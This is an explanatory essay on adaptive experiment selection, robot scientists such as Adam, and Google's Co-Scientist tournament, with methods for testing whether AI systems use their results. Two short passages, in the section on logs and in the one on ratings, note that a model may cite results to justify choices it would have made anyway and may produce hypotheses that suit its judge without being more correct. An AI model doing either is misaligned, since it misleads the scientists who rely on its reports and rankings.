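Further experiments can only remove hypotheses, so a and b can only shrink. The expression shrinks with them, which is the diminishing return the definition requires. Finding the threshold dose is a problem of this kind.

Even with this guarantee, planning several experiments ahead could still help, because ruling out 63% as much probability as the best policy may leave many hypotheses viable. Golovin and Krause prove a weaker guarantee for the number of experiments needed to reach a fixed goal, in which the possible excess over the best policy grows with the square of a logarithm.

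The strain comparison breaks the condition, because sequencing the second patient is worth 0 bits before the first result and 1 bit after it. The microbiologist can fix this by changing the goal from finding out whether the strains match to identifying both strains. Sequencing one patient then immediately gives 1 of the 2 bits needed, so a greedy program sequences both patients, which also answers the original question. Golovin and Krause note that a well-chosen substitute goal can sometimes restore diminishing returns.

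Noise can also make adaptive submodularity fail. After Birch's first image shows the drug inside the cells, the expected information gain from a second image is 0.21 bits. If the second image contradicts the first, the expected gain from a third rises to 0.53 bits. This increase means that information gain is not adaptive submodular, even in this simple case. Greedy choice still loses nothing here, because imaging is the only test in the example. Adaptive submodularity is therefore enough to guarantee that greedy choice works reasonably well, but it isn't necessary.

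In the worst cases, many measurements are worthless until a scientist has the right combination. Golovin and Krause use "treasure hunting" problems of this kind, where groups of observations encode a treasure's location in a complex way. They prove, under standard assumptions in complexity theory, that without adaptive submodularity no fast algorithm can guarantee more than a tiny fraction of the best policy's value. Lookahead can't solve all such problems either, unless it has time to search a huge number of possible futures.

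The theory also assumes that experiments reveal facts without changing them, so it doesn't directly apply when an experiment alters the system under study, for example by killing the cells that a later test would have used.

### The robot scientist Adam

Robot scientists combine AI with laboratory robotics to test hypotheses in real experiments (Gower, Korovin and colleagues, 2024, *The Use of AI-Robotic Systems for Scientific Discovery*). *Functional genomic hypothesis generation and experimentation by a robot scientist* (King, Whelan and colleagues, 2004) describes an early robot scientist that chose its own experiments on yeast. Its fully automated successor, Adam, followed at the end of 2005.

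The 2004 robot had to work out which genes encode which enzymes in the pathway that yeast uses to make three amino acids. Each enzyme turns one chemical into the next. A mutant that lacks the gene for one of these enzymes can't complete the pathway, so it doesn't grow on a basic medium. Adding a chemical from after the missing step can restore growth. Craven (2009), in *Refining Metabolic Network Models in the Robot Scientist Project*, gives the example of a mutant that fails to grow with added chorismate but grows with added prephenate. This suggests that the missing enzyme turns chorismate into prephenate. On an unbranched stretch of pathway, finding the missing step is like finding the threshold dose.

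Aberystwyth University's *Proof of Principle Experiments* describes the task, which involved eight genes and nine chemicals that the robot could add singly or in pairs. That made 45 possible experiments per gene and 360 in total. Running them all would have taken more than 180 days, but simulations showed that five rounds, or ten days, would be enough for most of the genes. The relative prices of the chemicals ranged from 10 to 9,375, so the cost of an experiment mattered as well as the information it would provide.

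Bryant, Muggleton and colleagues, in *Combining Inductive Logic Programming, Active Learning and Robotics*, had developed the selection rule. They began with the lowest expected cost of finding the one correct hypothesis:

EC(H, T) = min over t of [C_t + p(t) × EC(H⁺, T − t) + (1 − p(t)) × EC(H⁻, T − t)]

H is the set of remaining hypotheses and T is the set of available experiments. C_t is the price of experiment t, and p(t) is the probability that the yeast grows. H⁺ contains the hypotheses that would remain if the yeast grew, and H⁻ contains those that would remain if it did not. The cost is zero once only one hypothesis remains.

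This formula uses full lookahead, so the cost of each experiment includes the cost of the best later choices after every possible result. With 45 candidate experiments on one gene, there are up to 4.7 billion possible sequences of experiments and results over five rounds. The general problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly.

Bryant and colleagues therefore replaced everything after the next experiment with an estimate:

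C_t + C̄ × [p(t) × J(H⁺) + (1 − p(t)) × J(H⁻)]

C̄ is the average price of the other experiments. J is roughly the entropy of a set of hypotheses, which approximates how many more experiments it would take to find the correct hypothesis. The program chose the experiment with the lowest total, so it favoured cheap experiments with high expected information gain.

For example, suppose eight equally likely hypotheses remain and the other experiments cost 200 on average. Experiment X costs 10 and separates one hypothesis from the other seven. Experiment Y costs 53 and separates four from four. The rule estimates that X would leave an average of 2.625 further experiments and Y would leave 2. The estimated total costs are 535 for X and 453 for Y, so the program chooses Y even though X is cheaper.

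The rule accounted for the results of only one experiment at a time. But its goal was to identify the correct hypothesis, so any experiment that could rule out some hypotheses had immediate value. The rule therefore avoided the problem in the strain example, where the useful tests look worthless at first.

King and colleagues found that this rule cut costs 100-fold compared with choosing experiments at random and threefold compared with always choosing the cheapest one left. According to the science news site Hayadan, the 100-fold saving is in the cost of reaching 70% accuracy. Hayadan gives accuracies of 79.5% for the robot, 73.9% for cheapest-first and 57.4% for random choice. Craven also quotes a comparison with nine graduate computer scientists and biologists, in which the robot needed about as many rounds as the best human to reach a given accuracy.

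The robot achieved this with unreliable data. *The Robot Scientist Project* (King, Young and colleagues, 2005) reports noise of about 25% in the robot's growth readings, mostly because the equipment wasn't sterile and samples contaminated each other. A technician still moved plates in and out of the incubators, but nobody helped the robot design experiments or interpret results.

The 100-fold saving overstates the benefit of adapting because it comes from a comparison with random choice, which doesn't take prices into account, and some chemicals cost hundreds of times more than others. Cheapest-first choice also makes no use of earlier results, except to avoid repeating experiments, and its cost was within a factor of three of the robot's. Even the threefold saving combines two advantages, since the robot's rule was based on how informative each experiment would be as well as on earlier results.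 A comparison with an inexpensive, informative batch fixed in advance would have separated the two, but none of the three strategies used such a batch.

Adam later repeated the 2004 experiments without a technician and got slightly better results, according to Aberystwyth University's *Supporting Online Material*. This showed that a machine could run the whole adaptive loop, although it was still rediscovering known biology.

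Adam's new discoveries came from a different procedure. *The Automation of Science* (King, Rowland and colleagues, 2009) describes its search for the genes behind "orphan" enzymes, which scientists believed yeast had but could not link to specific genes. Adam looked for yeast genes that resembled known genes for the same enzymes in other organisms. It then tested each candidate with a standard design that compared a mutant for that gene with normal yeast, with and without an added chemical. *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery* (Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues, 2010) reports that Adam tested 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes and confirmed 12 of the hypotheses.

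Sverchkov and Craven write that Adam used the cost rule in its search for orphan enzymes, but the supporting material from Aberystwyth describes the standard comparison instead. The search is therefore good evidence that a robot can propose and test hypotheses, but weak evidence that adaptive choice led to the discoveries. Adam tested all 20 hypotheses, and a fixed list could have produced the same confirmations.

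One of Adam's conclusions was probably wrong. Adam hypothesised that a gene called YIL033C encodes the enzyme glutaminase, and all 11 chemicals it tested affected the mutant's growth as predicted. But other researchers had good evidence that the gene helps control enzymes, and this role could explain the same results. Adam's model of yeast contained no such control mechanisms, so Adam couldn't generate that explanation.

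Bayesian design can also make a program very confident in the best of several wrong hypotheses, because expected information gain measures uncertainty only among the hypotheses in the model. *Model Discovery Agent* (Murphy, 2026) addresses this by checking how well the current models predict new data. If the errors are too large, a language model proposes new models. Ordinary code, not the language model, then chooses the next experiment by approximating expected information gain.

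## A test for telling the two processes apart

Four questions, asked in this order, show whether a system works like Ash, like Birch or like a mixture of the two:

1. Does a new experimental result enter the process at all?
2. Does the next experiment depend on that result?
3. Who makes that choice: the model, a fixed script or a human?
4. Is the choice greedy, or does it use lookahead?

A yes to question 2 makes the process adaptive, even if a simple script makes the choice and looks only one step ahead.

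A result can enter the process without affecting the next experiment. Ash uses the results of its five tests to decide which drug to develop, but it chose all five tests beforehand. A language model can also read a result without changing what it does next. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers removed the evidence for the correct answer from the data that AI agents were analysing. Agents built on Claude still received 77% of the benchmark's credit. The agents noticed that the evidence was missing, but they had to pick an answer and often did so from memory or by ruling out the other options.

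An agent can also have a result without being able to use it. In *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (2026), agents usually had access to evidence that could separate the possible causes of a problem, but they couldn't work out what they should expect to see under each cause. Once the researchers told them what to expect, the agents found the decisive observation in the full record.

The next experiment can depend on a result even if the language model doesn't choose that experiment. The 2004 robot scientist used a formula to choose its experiments. A scaffold could also take the most effective drug so far and ask a language model for a similar one, without showing the model any data.

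A model that does choose the next experiment may still choose greedily. One way to find out is to change the number of experiments it has left. In the example of the two patients, a program with lookahead would compare symptoms if it had one test left and start sequencing if it had two. A greedy program would compare symptoms in both cases. A neural network trained on whole series of experiments might also switch, so this check doesn't show whether a system works out the later steps as it chooses or learned the right choice in training.

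It is worth checking for lookahead even when the next experiment doesn't depend on earlier results, because a system can also choose a fixed batch by planning several steps ahead.

### Replacing the real results

The decisive way to check whether a system's choice of experiment depends on earlier results is to stop it just before it chooses, replace the real results with shuffled or false ones, keep everything else fixed, and see whether the choice changes. A record of one run is not enough, because it does not show what the system would have done after different results.

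Language models choose partly at random, so a single comparison isn't enough. Let π(e | h) be the probability that the system chooses experiment e after history h, and let h′ be the same history with altered results. The size of the change is

D = ½ Σ_e |π(e | h) − π(e | h′)|

which is 0 if the altered results make no difference and 1 if the system never makes the same choice after both histories. Suppose an automated Birch has just learned that a drug did nothing. In 20 repeats, it checks 16 times whether the drug got into the cells and looks for a mechanism 4 times. After a false report that the drug worked, it checks for entry 3 times and looks for a mechanism 17 times. D is then 0.65. If the second set had been 14 and 6, D would be 0.1, which 20 repeats can't distinguish from chance. With hundreds of possible experiments, even two sets of repeats from the same history will differ, so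 the tester needs that difference as a baseline.

In *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025) shuffled results by pairing each tested gene with an outcome from another test. The agent still saw the same outcomes in the same proportions, but the data no longer showed which genes mattered.

Shuffling the results can miss some kinds of dependence on them. A system might follow the rule "if most of these drugs failed, try another class", and shuffling doesn't change how many failed. Shuffling also changes few labels when successes are rare. If only 3 of 128 tests succeeded, it changes at most 6. False results avoid both problems, but they have to be plausible, because a careful scientist might distrust data that contradict well-established biology. The tester also has to alter any notes, plots or summaries that the system made from the real results,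 or the system may recover those results from its own files.

A system can take results into account and still make the same choice after different ones. For example, an ideal experimenter searching for one infected blood sample among sixteen would prepare the same four mixtures whatever the early results were. The tester should therefore apply the check at several points in a run and on problems where a good experimenter's next choice would depend on the results.

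Published experiments of this kind have had mixed results. Gupta and colleagues found that shuffling made no difference to the number of successful experiments, while *Biology-in-the-loop* (2026) found that hiding which experiments had succeeded worsened the results of every language model it tested. Both studies measured success rather than whether the next choice changed. An agent could change all its choices after a shuffle and still find as many successes.

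More feedback also means more text and more model calls, which may help by themselves. To control for this, *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (2026), a study of software testing, used a placebo with the same template, number of rounds and amount of history, but with the faults found by earlier tests randomly reassigned. *CrashGym* (2026), which puts agents in simulated market crashes, compares adaptive experiments with observation alone, placebo tools and a fixed mix of experiments. The fixed mix helps separate the benefit of adapting from the benefit of experimenting at all.

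The same check can show which component makes the choice, if the tester alters the results for only one component. *FGSS-BO* (2026) did this by shuffling the outcomes that one part of a system used to manage its hypotheses, while other parts still had the true record.

Yang and Shi (2026), in *Lineage Is Memory*, separated the script's effect from the model's in a different way. Their systems improved a prompt or a short program over several rounds. The script made the model start each round from the original version in some runs and from the best version so far in others. They also varied how much the model saw of the failures. Keeping the best version raised accuracy by an average of 24 percentage points across seven tasks. A model that edited the best version and saw only four failures did 16 points better than one that started from the original each time and saw a summary of every failure.

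Earlier results therefore had much of their influence through the script's choice of starting point. The test didn't fully separate the two processes, because a better starting point also changed which failures the model saw. Most of the tasks also required the model to collect hidden rules from feedback, which favours a script that keeps progress from earlier rounds.

### What published logs can show

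When nobody has run the check, the scaffold's code is often the best evidence. If the code never passes results to whatever chooses the next experiment, the choice can't depend on them. Timestamps can also rule out dependence, since an experiment that began before the previous one finished can't have used its result.

It is harder to show from a single log that a choice did depend on a result. Suppose a drug failed and Birch then checked whether it had got into the cells. Birch might have run the same check after a success. The evidence is stronger when the next experiment contains a detail that only the result could have supplied, such as a dose just below the one that unexpectedly killed the cells. A model's stated reason is weaker evidence, because the model can cite a result to justify a choice it would have made anyway.

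*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) used a language model to label the steps in agents' logs, for example as forming a hypothesis, testing a prediction or updating a belief. Only 26% of the logs showed an agent revising a belief because evidence had refuted it. In *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026), an agent with an ordinary planning scaffold spent 83% of its steps on tests and none on explicit belief updates. An agent can change its tests without writing down a change of belief, so neither figure shows that the agents ignored their results when choosing the next experiment. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* proposes a protocol that ties every change of belief to a specific piece of evidence. This makes a log much easier to follow, but the log still covers only what the agent did after the results it actually got.

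Logs from many runs are more informative than a log from one. If several runs start with the same experiment and random noise gives them different results, the noise acts like a small randomised trial. A consistent difference in what the runs do next is then good evidence that the next step depends on the result. This doesn't work for runs that start with different experiments, because whatever made their first experiments differ could also have made their later ones differ.

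A complete log also lets someone run the decisive check later. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu et al., 2026) presents a collection of 121 runs of systems that repeatedly rewrite programs, including the prompts, scores and full code. The paper's software can rebuild a single step and repeat it with a different model or context, so a tester could use it to shuffle the scores before one choice. To follow the effects further, the tester would have to rerun all the later steps, because the logged versions still contain the original history.

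### Hard cases

Some tournaments feed reviewers' comments on one round of hypotheses into the next. The comments change what the system proposes, so shuffling them would probably change its output. But if the reviewers have only read and compared text, their comments add no new experimental result, and the process is still generate-and-rank search. The classification would change if a reviewer ran a simulation or analysed a dataset before commenting.

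Evolutionary program search looks similar to such a tournament but uses measured scores. FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system for mathematics and computer science, is an early example. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, describe each round:

1. A script picks two programs from a database, favouring those that are short and have high scores.
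2. It puts them into a prompt in order of score, and a language model writes a new version.
3. An evaluator runs the new program, scores it and adds it to the database if it is valid.

The database is divided into groups called islands. Periodically, the script clears the worst half of the islands and refills them with copies of successful programs from the others. The published results used about a million samples from the language model.

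A program's code determines its score, but a language model usually can't work out the score by reading the code, so running the program counts as an experiment. The scores determine which programs go into later prompts, so FunSearch is adaptive. The script selects which programs to build on, and the model generates the changes. The selection is greedy because it uses past scores without comparing what each program might lead to several rounds later. Keeping several islands makes the search more varied, but the script doesn't predict where each island will lead.

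If the script always supplied the same initial program, the search would become a large fixed batch of experiments followed by a choice of the best. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared such a batch with the evolutionary system ShinkaEvolve on nine mathematical problems, with a budget of $20 per problem. The batch matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems. A second baseline, which gave the model randomly chosen earlier programs that had run successfully, regardless of their scores, matched or beat it on six. ShinkaEvolve ran only once per problem, so these counts are uncertain. *ShinkaEvolve* (2025) reports the developers' own tests, in which favouring high-scoring programs clearly beat starting from the same program every time.

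An adaptive system isn't always better than a simple batch. In *The Little Scientist*, Smith (2026) tested ten versions of a loop in which an agent repeatedly wrote and tested programs for finding patterns in DNA. Seven failed to beat repeated one-shot sampling from the same model. The best version had no scientific-method instructions, but it still had some feedback because the agent was given its last attempt along with the problem and the interface, and nothing else.

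A written protocol with if-then branches is also adaptive. Suppose Birch's staff write down, before the first drug test, how they will follow up each possible result. A false result would change the next experiment, so the protocol passes the decisive check. But the technician who follows it makes no choices, because the staff made them all when they wrote the protocol, and they may have used a lot of lookahead.

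*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar et al., 2022) offers a way to distinguish this kind of reaction from choosing an action for its consequences. It defines agents, roughly, as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. If someone rewired a heater so that it cooled the room, an existing thermostat would still switch it on when the room got cold. So the thermostat isn't an agent by this definition, even though it reacts to every reading. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known the heater would cool the room, so the thermostat and its design process together do count as an agent.

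The equivalent test for Birch would change what an experiment does instead of its result. Suppose a new dye lights up when the drug is absent from the cells, not when it is present. The protocol would stay the same until the staff heard about the dye and rewrote it. A language model that chose each experiment would pass the test only if it changed its plans after reading about the dye.

Large batches leave few opportunities to adapt. Gupta and colleagues ran five rounds of 128 tests. The first round had no earlier results to use, so results could affect the choice of batch only four times. *LILO* (2025) simulates the same kind of work with eight batches, which leaves seven opportunities.

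Even a few opportunities to choose tests using earlier results can matter a great deal. In the search for a threshold dose, each round of b tests divides the remaining range into b + 1 parts, so R rounds can distinguish (b + 1)^R possible thresholds. A single batch of 640 tests can distinguish 641 thresholds, while the same number of tests split into five rounds of 128 can distinguish about 36 billion. The system can still use generate-and-rank search to fill each batch, for example by scoring every untested gene and taking the top 128.

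A system can also generate and rank whole experimental plans. Suppose a language model writes 50 plans of three experiments each, and a judge picks the plan most likely to explain why Birch's drug failed. The judge is using lookahead if it considers what the three experiments would show together. If the laboratory then carries out the winning plan regardless of the results, the process isn't adaptive. It becomes adaptive if the plan contains branches that depend on earlier results, or if the system writes and ranks new plans after each result.

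### Applying the questions level by level

Most real systems combine the two processes, so classifying a whole system as one or the other can be misleading. AlphaEvolve, a successor to FunSearch, involves several kinds of choice. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025) describes the automated choices, and *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes how people work with the system.

| Choice | How results affect it | Who chooses |
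|---|---|---|
| Which earlier programs to build on | Measured scores guide the sampling | Script |
| How to change the code | The prompt can show scores and outputs | Language model |
| Whether a program goes on to harder tests | It must do well enough on the easier ones | Script, using tests that the user supplied |
| How to state the problem | Experts revise it after seeing early solutions | People |

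Users can also run generate-and-rank search inside an adaptive system by having a language model grade programs for qualities such as simplicity and discard those that fall short.

The human level can be the slowest and still have a large effect. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* reports that experts spent many months finding the constraints and scoring rules that best guided AlphaEvolve. FunSearch found a program that slightly improved a bound in the cap set problem, which asks how many points can fit in a grid without any three lying on a line. The researchers read the program, noticed that it treated certain groups of coordinates symmetrically, and based their next step on this symmetry, which improved the bound much further.

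The decisive test has to be applied to one level at a time, because a system could pass at one level and fail at the other. Shuffling AlphaEvolve's scores would test the choices made within a run, and giving the experts false solutions would test how they revise the problem.

### Selection and control

In *Selection vs Control* (2019), the AI safety researcher Abram Demski drew a related distinction between two types of optimisation. A selection process can try any option in a set and get feedback on it, and only the final output matters. Demski's main example is simulated annealing, an algorithm that repeatedly tries a candidate solution and scores it. A control process takes a single path through the world, and every step affects both the outcome and the options that remain. Demski's main example is a heat-seeking missile.

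Ash's ranking is clearly selection. Demski says the most basic form of selection is a filter that accepts some options and rejects others. Demski also expects selection and control to occur inside each other. A chess program is a control process because every move counts towards the result of the game, but it chooses each move by selection, comparing many possibilities. A laboratory that ranks several plans before each experiment has the same structure.

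The two distinctions classify searches differently when earlier results guide what to try next. In the search for a threshold dose, every dose is always available, testing one doesn't change the others, and only the final answer matters. The search is therefore selection by Demski's criteria, although the best strategy is adaptive. FunSearch is a similar case. Demski partly accounts for this by noting that a good search has to choose what to evaluate next, which is a control problem because every evaluation uses resources. He also mentions searches that plan their test points to reveal the most information. On this account, Birch's choice of experiments is a control process inside a search for a drug.

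Demski's distinction also depends on whether the results along the way matter in themselves. Suppose the same rule chooses doses for cells in a dish and for patients in a trial. Only the final answer matters in the cell experiment, but in the trial each patient's result matters too. Demski would class the trial as control, as he does the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a player repeatedly chooses among options with uncertain rewards and keeps the reward from each try. The four questions have the same answers in both experiments.

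Demski was not sure where the boundary between selection and control lay, and suggested that they might be two ways of analysing a system instead of two kinds of system. In *search in territory vs search in map* (2021), John Wentworth argued that it is usually more useful to ask whether a search runs on a model of the world or on the world itself. His example was picking from a pile the heaviest rock that doesn't outweigh a reference weight. Someone could compare the rocks on a balance, keeping the best one so far, or weigh every rock, enter the weights in a spreadsheet and search that.

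Ranking untested hypotheses and the spreadsheet search are both searches in a model, although the spreadsheet search uses new measurements. Those measurements are a fixed batch, because the person weighs every rock regardless of what the others weigh. The search with the balance is slightly adaptive, because the person first compares each rock with the reference, puts it back if it is heavier, and compares it with the best rock so far only if it is lighter.

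## Google's AI co-scientist: a tournament of untested hypotheses

Google's Co-Scientist writes hypotheses, reviews them and ranks them in a tournament before anyone tests one in a laboratory. In its published biomedical projects, human experts then picked a few of the top candidates for testing. Each such run is a generate-and-rank search, though it can look like learning from experiments because so much of its output feeds back into later steps.

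### One run, from research goal to ranked list

Suppose the staff at Ash ask Co-Scientist for an existing drug that might treat their eye disease. Their request can be one sentence or a long document with hundreds of papers attached. Co-Scientist turns it into a plan that lists the constraints and the criteria for judging answers. According to Gottweis and colleagues, the default criteria are that a hypothesis should fit the goal, be plausible, new and testable, and not lead to unsafe research. Several agents then work from the plan. In the version that produced the published results, they all ran on Google's Gemini 2.0 models with different instructions.

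The Generation agent writes the first hypotheses. It can search for papers and build on them, simulate a debate between experts, or look for assumptions that would lead to a discovery if they were true. For Ash, it might propose a blood-pressure drug that blocks a protein involved in the disease.

The Reflection agent reviews each hypothesis. A quick review without any tools discards ideas with obvious flaws. The rest get a full review with a literature search. A deeper review splits a hypothesis into its assumptions and checks each one separately. Another review looks for puzzling published results that the hypothesis would explain. In a simulation review, the agent simulates the proposed experiment or mechanism step by step and lists ways it could fail. Gottweis and colleagues acknowledge that this depends on whether language models have learned enough science to predict what would happen.

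The Ranking agent runs the tournament. Every new hypothesis starts with an Elo rating of 1200. The agent compares top-ranked hypotheses in simulated debates with several turns, and lower-ranked ones in a single quick comparison. A Proximity agent measures how similar the hypotheses are, and the Ranking agent is more likely to match similar ones. Ash's blood-pressure drug would therefore often be compared with other drugs that act on the same protein. The Ranking agent also prioritizes new and highly ranked hypotheses for matches.

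The Evolution agent writes new hypotheses based on the top-ranked ones. It may combine two of them, simplify one, make one more practical or deliberately move away from them all. It never edits or replaces an existing hypothesis, so if it writes a worse version of Ash's leading idea, the original stays in the tournament and the new version has to beat it to rank higher.

The Meta-review agent reads the reviews and debates, summarises recurring problems, and adds the summary to the other agents' prompts without changing the model. Gottweis and colleagues give the example of a search for a drug to treat ALS, a disease of the nervous system. If 90% of reviews mention that a candidate can't get from the blood into the brain, the summary includes a reminder to check for this in all later reviews. At the end of the run, the Meta-review agent writes an overview of the leading ideas and suggests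 experiments for them.

A Supervisor agent allocates computation among these activities and decides when to stop. It tracks how many hypotheses are waiting for review, how the tournament is going, and whether new ideas or rewrites of old ones have been more successful. If rewrites are doing better, it can run the Evolution agent more often. According to Google DeepMind, most of the computation goes into checking hypotheses rather than writing them.

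Scientists can intervene during the run by changing the goal, writing reviews or entering their own hypotheses in the tournament.

### Ratings that the system gives itself

The main evidence that longer runs give better hypotheses comes from Elo ratings across 203 research goals. Gottweis and colleagues divided each run into ten equal periods and recorded the best rating and the average of the ten best ratings for hypotheses from each period. Both measures rose over the run.

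The ratings come from Co-Scientist's own comparisons, so they show that its judge preferred the later hypotheses. They don't measure quality on a fixed scale, so even a tournament of poor hypotheses will produce some high ratings.

Gottweis and colleagues point out that the system doesn't directly optimise Elo. But the Evolution agent builds on the highest-rated hypotheses, and the Meta-review agent passes on criticisms that recur in debates. Later hypotheses can therefore fit the judge's preferences better without being closer to the truth.

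The same problem affects a comparison with other models, in which Co-Scientist's own judge did all the scoring. Seven biomedical experts wrote 15 difficult research goals and gave their own best guess for each. Co-Scientist's hypotheses eventually had higher Elo ratings than the experts' guesses and the answers from other models, including OpenAI's o1. Two newer models, o3-mini-high and DeepSeek R1, were competitive while using much less computation. The experts' guesses also rose in rating when Co-Scientist rewrote them, and ended up rated higher than Co-Scientist's own hypotheses.

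GPQA diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry with known answers, provides a more independent check. Gottweis and Natarajan report that answers with higher Elo ratings were more likely to be correct. Choosing the top-rated answer to each question gave an accuracy of 78.4%. The tournament's ratings therefore carry some information about correctness, at least for questions that existing knowledge can settle.

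Tests of the individual agents suggest that a single review is much less informative. Gottweis and colleagues measured how often a review scored a correct answer above an incorrect one. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect reviewer would score 1. On GPQA, with the smaller Gemini 2.0 Flash model, the Reflection agent scored 0.643 without a search tool and 0.651 with it. On a dataset the team built, feedback from the Meta-review agent raised the score from 0.521 to 0.597.

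Literature search made Co-Scientist much better at recognising old ideas, but only slightly better at recognising correct answers. The team gave the Reflection agent already published ideas, which should have scored low for novelty. Their average novelty score was 6.14 out of 10 without search and 2.38 with it.

Experts also rated the four systems' outputs for 11 of the 15 goals, without knowing which system had produced each one. Co-Scientist had the highest average scores for novelty (3.64 out of 5) and impact (3.09). It also had the best average preference rank, 2.36 on a scale where 1 is best and 4 is worst, but this is weak evidence that experts preferred it. Random ranking would average 2.5, and with only 11 goals, a given system would average 2.36 or better by chance about 40% of the time. Gottweis and colleagues say that larger studies are needed for reliable conclusions.

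### Who chose the leukaemia drugs

Laboratory tests provide better evidence about the hypotheses, but people did much of the selection before those tests. The largest project looked for existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia (AML), an aggressive blood cancer. It began with a list of 2,300 approved drugs and 33 types of cancer, or about 76,000 possible pairs. (The 2026 paper counts 34 types.)

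| Step | Number of drugs | Who or what chose them |
|---|---|---|
| Starting list | 2,300 | Researchers |
| AML candidates shown to oncologists | 30 | Co-Scientist's ranking, with score cut-offs |
| First laboratory tests | 5 | Oncologists |
| Active in the first tests | 3 | Laboratory result |
| Tests of drugs new to AML | 3 | Experts, from a new ranked list |
| Active in those tests | 1 | Laboratory result |

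The oncologists chose five of the 30 candidates, mainly for their likely effects on several processes involved in AML. Binimetinib, pacritinib and cerivastatin reduced the survival of leukaemia cells. Pravastatin and dimethyl fumarate had little or no effect.

It isn't clear how much the tournament contributed to the three successes out of five. Gottweis and colleagues report no tests of the 25 candidates that the oncologists passed over, or of approved drugs chosen at random. Without such a comparison, the successes could have come from Co-Scientist's ranking, the oncologists' knowledge or an assay in which many drugs would have looked active.

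Some of these drugs also had earlier evidence. Binimetinib is an approved melanoma drug, and a previous clinical trial had found limited benefit in heavily treated AML patients. Co-Scientist proposed giving it to newly diagnosed patients instead. In a later analysis, it identified frail, heavily treated patients as a promising group because binimetinib should interact less with their antifungal drugs. The two proposed groups are nearly opposite, and the cell tests can't show which would benefit more.

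The team then asked for drugs with no earlier evidence in AML. Experts chose nanvuranlat, leflunomide and KIRA6 from the new ranked list, and only KIRA6 worked well. In February 2025, the team reported that its IC50, the concentration that produces half of the maximum inhibition, was 13, 517 and 817 nanomolar (nM) in three leukaemia cell lines. A lower IC50 means a more potent drug.

The 2026 paper revises the figures and adds a control line of cells without leukaemia. KIRA6's IC50 is now 10 nM in the most sensitive leukaemia line, 144 nM in a second, 870 nM in a third and 1,750 nM in a fourth, compared with 180 nM in the control cells. Gottweis and colleagues emphasise the 18-fold difference between the control cells and the most sensitive line. However, KIRA6 inhibited the control cells at a lower concentration than it did two of the four leukaemia lines. It may be useful against one kind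 of AML, but these tests don't support it as a treatment for AML in general.

The two rounds of testing did not form an adaptive loop, because Co-Scientist did not use the results for the first five drugs to choose the next three. Gottweis and colleagues report that the system received no additional inputs when it wrote the second list, such as feedback from experts or scores from DepMap, a database of genes that cancer cells depend on. Researchers decided to run another search and chose what it should look for.

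A third set of experiments tested seven drug combinations that Co-Scientist had proposed. In one leukaemia line, the drugs in most combinations worked better together than expected, but results in the other line were mixed. To analyse the combinations, the team first had to measure how the cells responded to different doses of 11 individual drugs. Again, people carried information from one set of experiments to the next.

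The work took little expert time compared with the length of a laboratory project. For the combination therapies, a clinician wrote the initial prompt in less than an hour, and choosing candidates for testing took about three hours. Though brief, this selection determined which of the system's hypotheses were tested.

### Liver scarring and bacterial genes

The second project looked for treatments for liver fibrosis, a build-up of scar tissue. Co-Scientist proposed targets among the proteins that control how cells use their DNA. Experts selected three of 15 hypotheses, and the system suggested drugs for the targets in those three. A Stanford team tested the drugs on organoids, small three-dimensional cultures of human liver tissue.

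Gottweis and colleagues report that drugs for two of the three targets reduced fibrosis without poisoning the cells. In their 2025 announcement, Gottweis and Natarajan had said that all the suggested treatments showed promising activity. One of the successful drugs, vorinostat, is already an approved cancer treatment. Tech Times' *Gemini for Science Launches With Peer-Reviewed Benchmarks* (2026) reports that vorinostat reduced one kind of fibrosis-related change in the cells' chromatin, the packaged form of DNA, by 91%. This is evidence that Co-Scientist can suggest useful experiments. As with leukaemia, however, the results for three selected hypotheses don't show how the other 12 would have performed.

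In the third project, researchers at Imperial College London tested the system on a question they had already answered but not yet published. They were studying cf-PICIs, pieces of DNA that move between bacteria and can carry genes for antibiotic resistance. A cf-PICI makes its own protein shell but needs a tail to enter a new bacterium. It takes the tail from a phage, a virus that infects bacteria. The question was how the same cf-PICIs had reached so many bacterial species.

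After two days, Co-Scientist's top-ranked hypothesis was that cf-PICIs can use tails from different phages to enter different species. This matched the laboratory's unpublished result.

There is some dispute about how much of the answer was already public. *New Scientist* reported in March 2025 that the Imperial group had published a paper in 2023 about cf-PICIs taking tails from phages, and that the researchers had given this paper to Co-Scientist. José Penadés, one of the group's leaders, replied that the necessary information was already available in separate pieces and that the system had put them together. On his account, the result shows that the system can usefully combine existing findings, which a search can do without new experiments. Combining them wasn't trivial, because the researchers themselves had believed that the elements could use a narrower range of tails.

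### Applying the four questions

No new laboratory result entered the search during these three projects. The agents read about past experiments and sometimes worked through hypothetical ones, but the laboratory tests took place either before the project began or after the system had ranked its hypotheses. The decisive check requires shuffling new results, and these projects had none to shuffle.

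Scientists can give Co-Scientist laboratory results through a private collection of papers and experimental data that it can search, or by mentioning a new finding in a review or a revised goal. If Ash's staff entered the result of a failed drug test and then tested whatever the system proposed next, Ash and Co-Scientist together would be following an adaptive process, with a person returning the results to the system.

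In a protein design example from Gottweis and colleagues, Co-Scientist uses AlphaFold's predictions as feedback. Such a prediction counts as a computational experiment because the language model can't work out the protein's shape from the papers it has read. If the system changes the protein in response to a poor prediction and checks it again, that part of the run is adaptive. The leukaemia, fibrosis and bacterial projects provide no evidence of a similar loop.

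Human experts chose the laboratory experiments, using Co-Scientist's ranking as a guide. There is little evidence about whether the experts or the system used lookahead. The tournament focuses on whether proposals are new, correct and testable, and doesn't calculate how a result would affect the value of later experiments. If a proposal contains several experiments, though, a judge could consider what they would reveal together.

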